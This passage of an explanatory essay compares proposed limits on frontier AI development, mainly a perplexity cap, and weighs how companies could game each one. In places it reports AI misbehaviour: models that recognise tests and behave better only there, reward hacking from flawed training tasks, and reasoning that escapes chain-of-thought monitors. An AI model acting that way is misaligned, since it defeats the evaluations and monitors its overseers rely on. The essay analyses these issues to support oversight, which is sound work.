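4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
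5. They resume.

In response to the July break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its own training, which was only the second step of the plan. Under the full plan, its rivals would have stopped similar work too.

A failed test is more direct evidence of danger than a count of operations, and an announcement would reach every company at once. But companies would pause only if someone found the problem. A company that tests less thoroughly will trigger fewer pauses, and one that finds something alarming has to tell its rivals what its model can do. Companies would also need the same tests and pass mark, or a model could fail at one company and pass at another.

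Testing is becoming less reliable just as the plan would need it most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, report that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

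### A cap on research compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. The cap would limit the process that produces dangerous models instead of taking effect only after one appears.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers compute caps to any limit on finished models. A company barred from building a stronger model can still discover how to build one, and those discoveries accumulate. His second choice is a delay before a company uses a new model, as in Anthropic's 14-day wait.

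Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips, Finch has 40,000, and each company may use a quarter of its chips for capabilities research. Alder can use 25,000 and Finch 10,000, so Alder keeps its lead and both give up the same share. But if Alder buys another 100,000 chips, it can double the number it uses for this research without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the companies would also have to cap their total chips or lower the share as they bought more.

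It would be hard to detect a breach of a limit on the share of resources devoted to capabilities research. Chips used for experiments look the same from outside as chips used to answer customers' questions. Even an inspector inside the building would have to classify the work, and a team that trains a stronger model to help it catch misbehaviour could call that either safety or capabilities research. Half is the most obvious share to choose, but it might restrain a company that now devotes 80 percent to capabilities research without affecting one that devotes 40 percent.

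### Keeping humans in control

Several governments have used similar language about human control of AI. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. According to China's account of a November meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

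In Schelling's test, where people win a prize for writing down the same limit, many would write "humans stay in control", but few would agree on what violates it. Suppose an AI at the developer Alder designs and trains its own successor, and every evening a manager reads a one-page summary and clicks "approve". Alder, or a government that wants Alder to win, could still say that a human is in control.

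The pledge places the same burden on every signatory because it doesn't yet require any of them to stop anything. It could still help a later agreement, as the Geneva Protocol did for poison gas, if governments attached a rule that others could check. One such rule would bar AI systems from starting a large training run until a named person has approved the plan. Checking whether that person understood the plan would be harder.

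### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more exact kind of limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Perplexity depends only on pretraining.

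Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for each of the n tokens in a test text, the tester works out

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. This number is also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

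OpenAI measured its models on code from its own software. The first two figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the next two from 机器之心. The last column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
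| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Pachocki's window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, so even small differences like these can matter. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be better at recognising tests and harder to check with today's methods.

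He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki expects new abilities in this window, but he has not proposed it as a cap. If developers wanted a memorable cap in that range, a perplexity of exactly 2 would be an obvious choice. Its natural logarithm, 0.693, is inside the window, and "no better than a coin toss between two tokens" is easier to remember than 0.68.

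This number is worth tracking. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it keeps falling as models improve, whereas exam scores level off once models answer nearly every question correctly. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) found that public models' average scores on standard tests rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text, which is equivalent to predicting it.

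Log-perplexity is also falling quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. If the unreleased model's successors kept to the newer rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than three months and 0.68 about seven weeks later. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half.

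Part of the apparent acceleration could come from a flaw in the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen data to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that such a flaw explains the shape of the graph. 机器之心 reports that METR also found that scores on a broad index of ability hadn't sped up as much as the fall in loss. So nobody can say with much confidence what a model at 0.69 will be able to do.

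### Different tokens and different texts

Anthropic's latest released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, while GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761. Each company uses its own data and units, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic is far ahead.

Companies that split text into tokens differently get different scores on the same text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose Alder and Finch have equally good models, and each model's negative log probabilities for a 5,000-character passage add up to 910. Alder splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its average is 0.91 per token. Finch splits it into 1,300 tokens, so its average is 0.70. A limit of 0.70 per token would stop Finch but leave Alder well short of the limit, even though their models are equally good.

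Dividing by characters instead gives both companies 0.182. Several people at OpenAI replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment is easy and that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific formula. But part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company that sincerely wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them. Since companies already suspect one another's motives, this could matter more than the arithmetic.

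Agreeing on which text to use is harder. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model's perplexity on one kind may not predict its perplexity on another. A limit based on OpenAI's code might be a poor measure of a model's knowledge of viruses. If the companies use a mixture, they have to agree on how much of it should be code, and each may prefer the mixture that makes its own model look furthest from the limit.

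### What perplexity leaves out

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan praises Pachocki for publishing the data and gives Anthropic's own figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Perplexity doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. The ability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

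| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A cap of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to show a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

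Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below the loss that GPT-5.2 later reached, OpenAI could have kept the agreement and still made nearly all the progress it made in that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse while giving up almost nothing. Suppose Alder's model assigns 2 percent of its probability to a nonsense token that never appears. Every real token then gets 98 percent of its former probability, and log-perplexity rises by −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. That increase equals the full width of Pachocki's window, but the model still ranks the real tokens in the same order.

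An auditor would easily find that trick. Other tricks, such as changing how quickly the model learns near the end of pretraining or training it on a goal other than predicting the next token, are harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so Alder would lose nothing by raising it. To get a lower ability score, Alder would have to sell a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks most other measures are easier to game.

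The third objection is that a cap could make models less safe. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would probably rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks for reinforcement learning, and rewarding the wrong behaviour in even one of them may teach the model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want.

Kaplan gives some evidence, which he calls preliminary, from four recent Claude models that went through the second stage at the same time. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less bad behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

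OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to produce better monitors too. The evidence on one side covers only four models, and the worry on the other is plausible, so it isn't clear whether a cap on pretraining alone would reduce or increase the danger.

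### Support for an imperfect cap

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki had named several of these problems himself. He acknowledged that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare, that perplexity doesn't show which dangers to test for, and that it misses progress outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either.

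Larsen and his co-authors, of the AI Futures Project, examined a simple version in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down. They expect a third party could create a shared test text fairly easily. The difficulty of choosing a perplexity level doesn't worry them, because they want AI development to slow down now.

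They worry more about gaming and about what companies would do in the meantime. Their extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would need to read the company's code and data to find subtler versions.

The other worry is an overhang, a store of progress that a company has made but not yet used. Suppose Alder stays at the cap for a year but keeps improving its algorithms. If Alder then breaks the cap, or the developers raise it, Alder could make much of a year's progress in one jump. A thief could also steal the new algorithms and use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues note that other limits have the same problem. Under a compute-share cap, for example, a company could switch its chips back to capabilities research.

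They support the perplexity cap anyway, because an overhang is harmful on balance only if the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. Developers could also lift the cap gradually. But they suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. So they would also limit new algorithms, and they want a reasonable outsider to judge compliance. Pachocki's post doesn't assign that role to anyone.

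### One line or several measures

None of the candidates does well by every standard:

| Limit | Stands out | Others can see a breach | Same meaning for every company | Similar cost | Hard to game | Tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt before smarter-than-human AI | Yes | Too late | No | Favours the leader | No | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes, but with two rival numbers | Only with an audit | Mostly | Favours the most efficient | Partly | Less each year |
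| Failed danger tests | Partly | Only if companies report them | Only with shared tests | Varies | No | Yes, if the tests work |
| Share of compute for research | Partly | Only with an audit | No | Roughly | No | Partly |
| Humans stay in control | Yes | No | No | Yes, while it requires nothing | No | Partly |
| Perplexity | Partly | Only with an audit | After adjustment | Favours those strong in reinforcement learning | No | Partly |

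Developers can choose one imperfect line and defend it, or combine several measures and let outsiders judge the result. Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree to common limits. Pachocki wants the first limit to rest on one key measure, though he allows for others.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that the usual measures of performance deserve no more attention than how much of the work of building new models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add three things: an ability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators based inside each company would check the results, including those for models the public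 can't use.

A cap on the ability index could stop Anthropic first, because its strongest internal model scores 186.3, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Proposing this cap therefore doesn't look like an attempt to choose a limit that suits Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and doesn't know how OpenAI's unreleased model would score.

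Suppose each measure catches 60 percent of dangerous models, and Alder and Finch agree 95 percent of the time on whether a model has crossed it. With one measure, they miss 40 percent of dangerous models and disagree on 5 percent of all models. If they use four and pause when a model crosses any of them, they miss under 3 percent of dangerous models (0.4⁴) but disagree on at least one measure for 19 percent of all models (1 − 0.95⁴). This assumes the measures fail independently, which is optimistic, since a model that recognises tests could evade several at once.

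Companies that choose the single line therefore give up a good deal of safety, because they can all respect it while reinforcement learning makes their models more dangerous. The public may also believe that the problem is under control. If companies choose several measures instead, they no longer have a limit that everyone can recognise. A company that slightly exceeds the limit on one measure and stays well below the others can argue that it has kept to the spirit of the agreement, just as Pell could argue that an eleventh boat was harmless.

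Developers also have to trust the evaluators, who may not be free to say what they saw. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. A rival reading the report would have to take much of it on trust. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

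METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The two approaches could therefore be combined, with evaluators using several measures in private and announcing a single public verdict of "continue" or "stop". Alder and Finch would need to agree only on whose verdict to follow, and neither would have to reveal its methods to the other. Setting this up could take longer than OpenAI takes to reach 0.70, so a rough perplexity cap may be worthwhile in the meantime, provided that companies set an end date and don't treat the cap as permission to do anything else they like.
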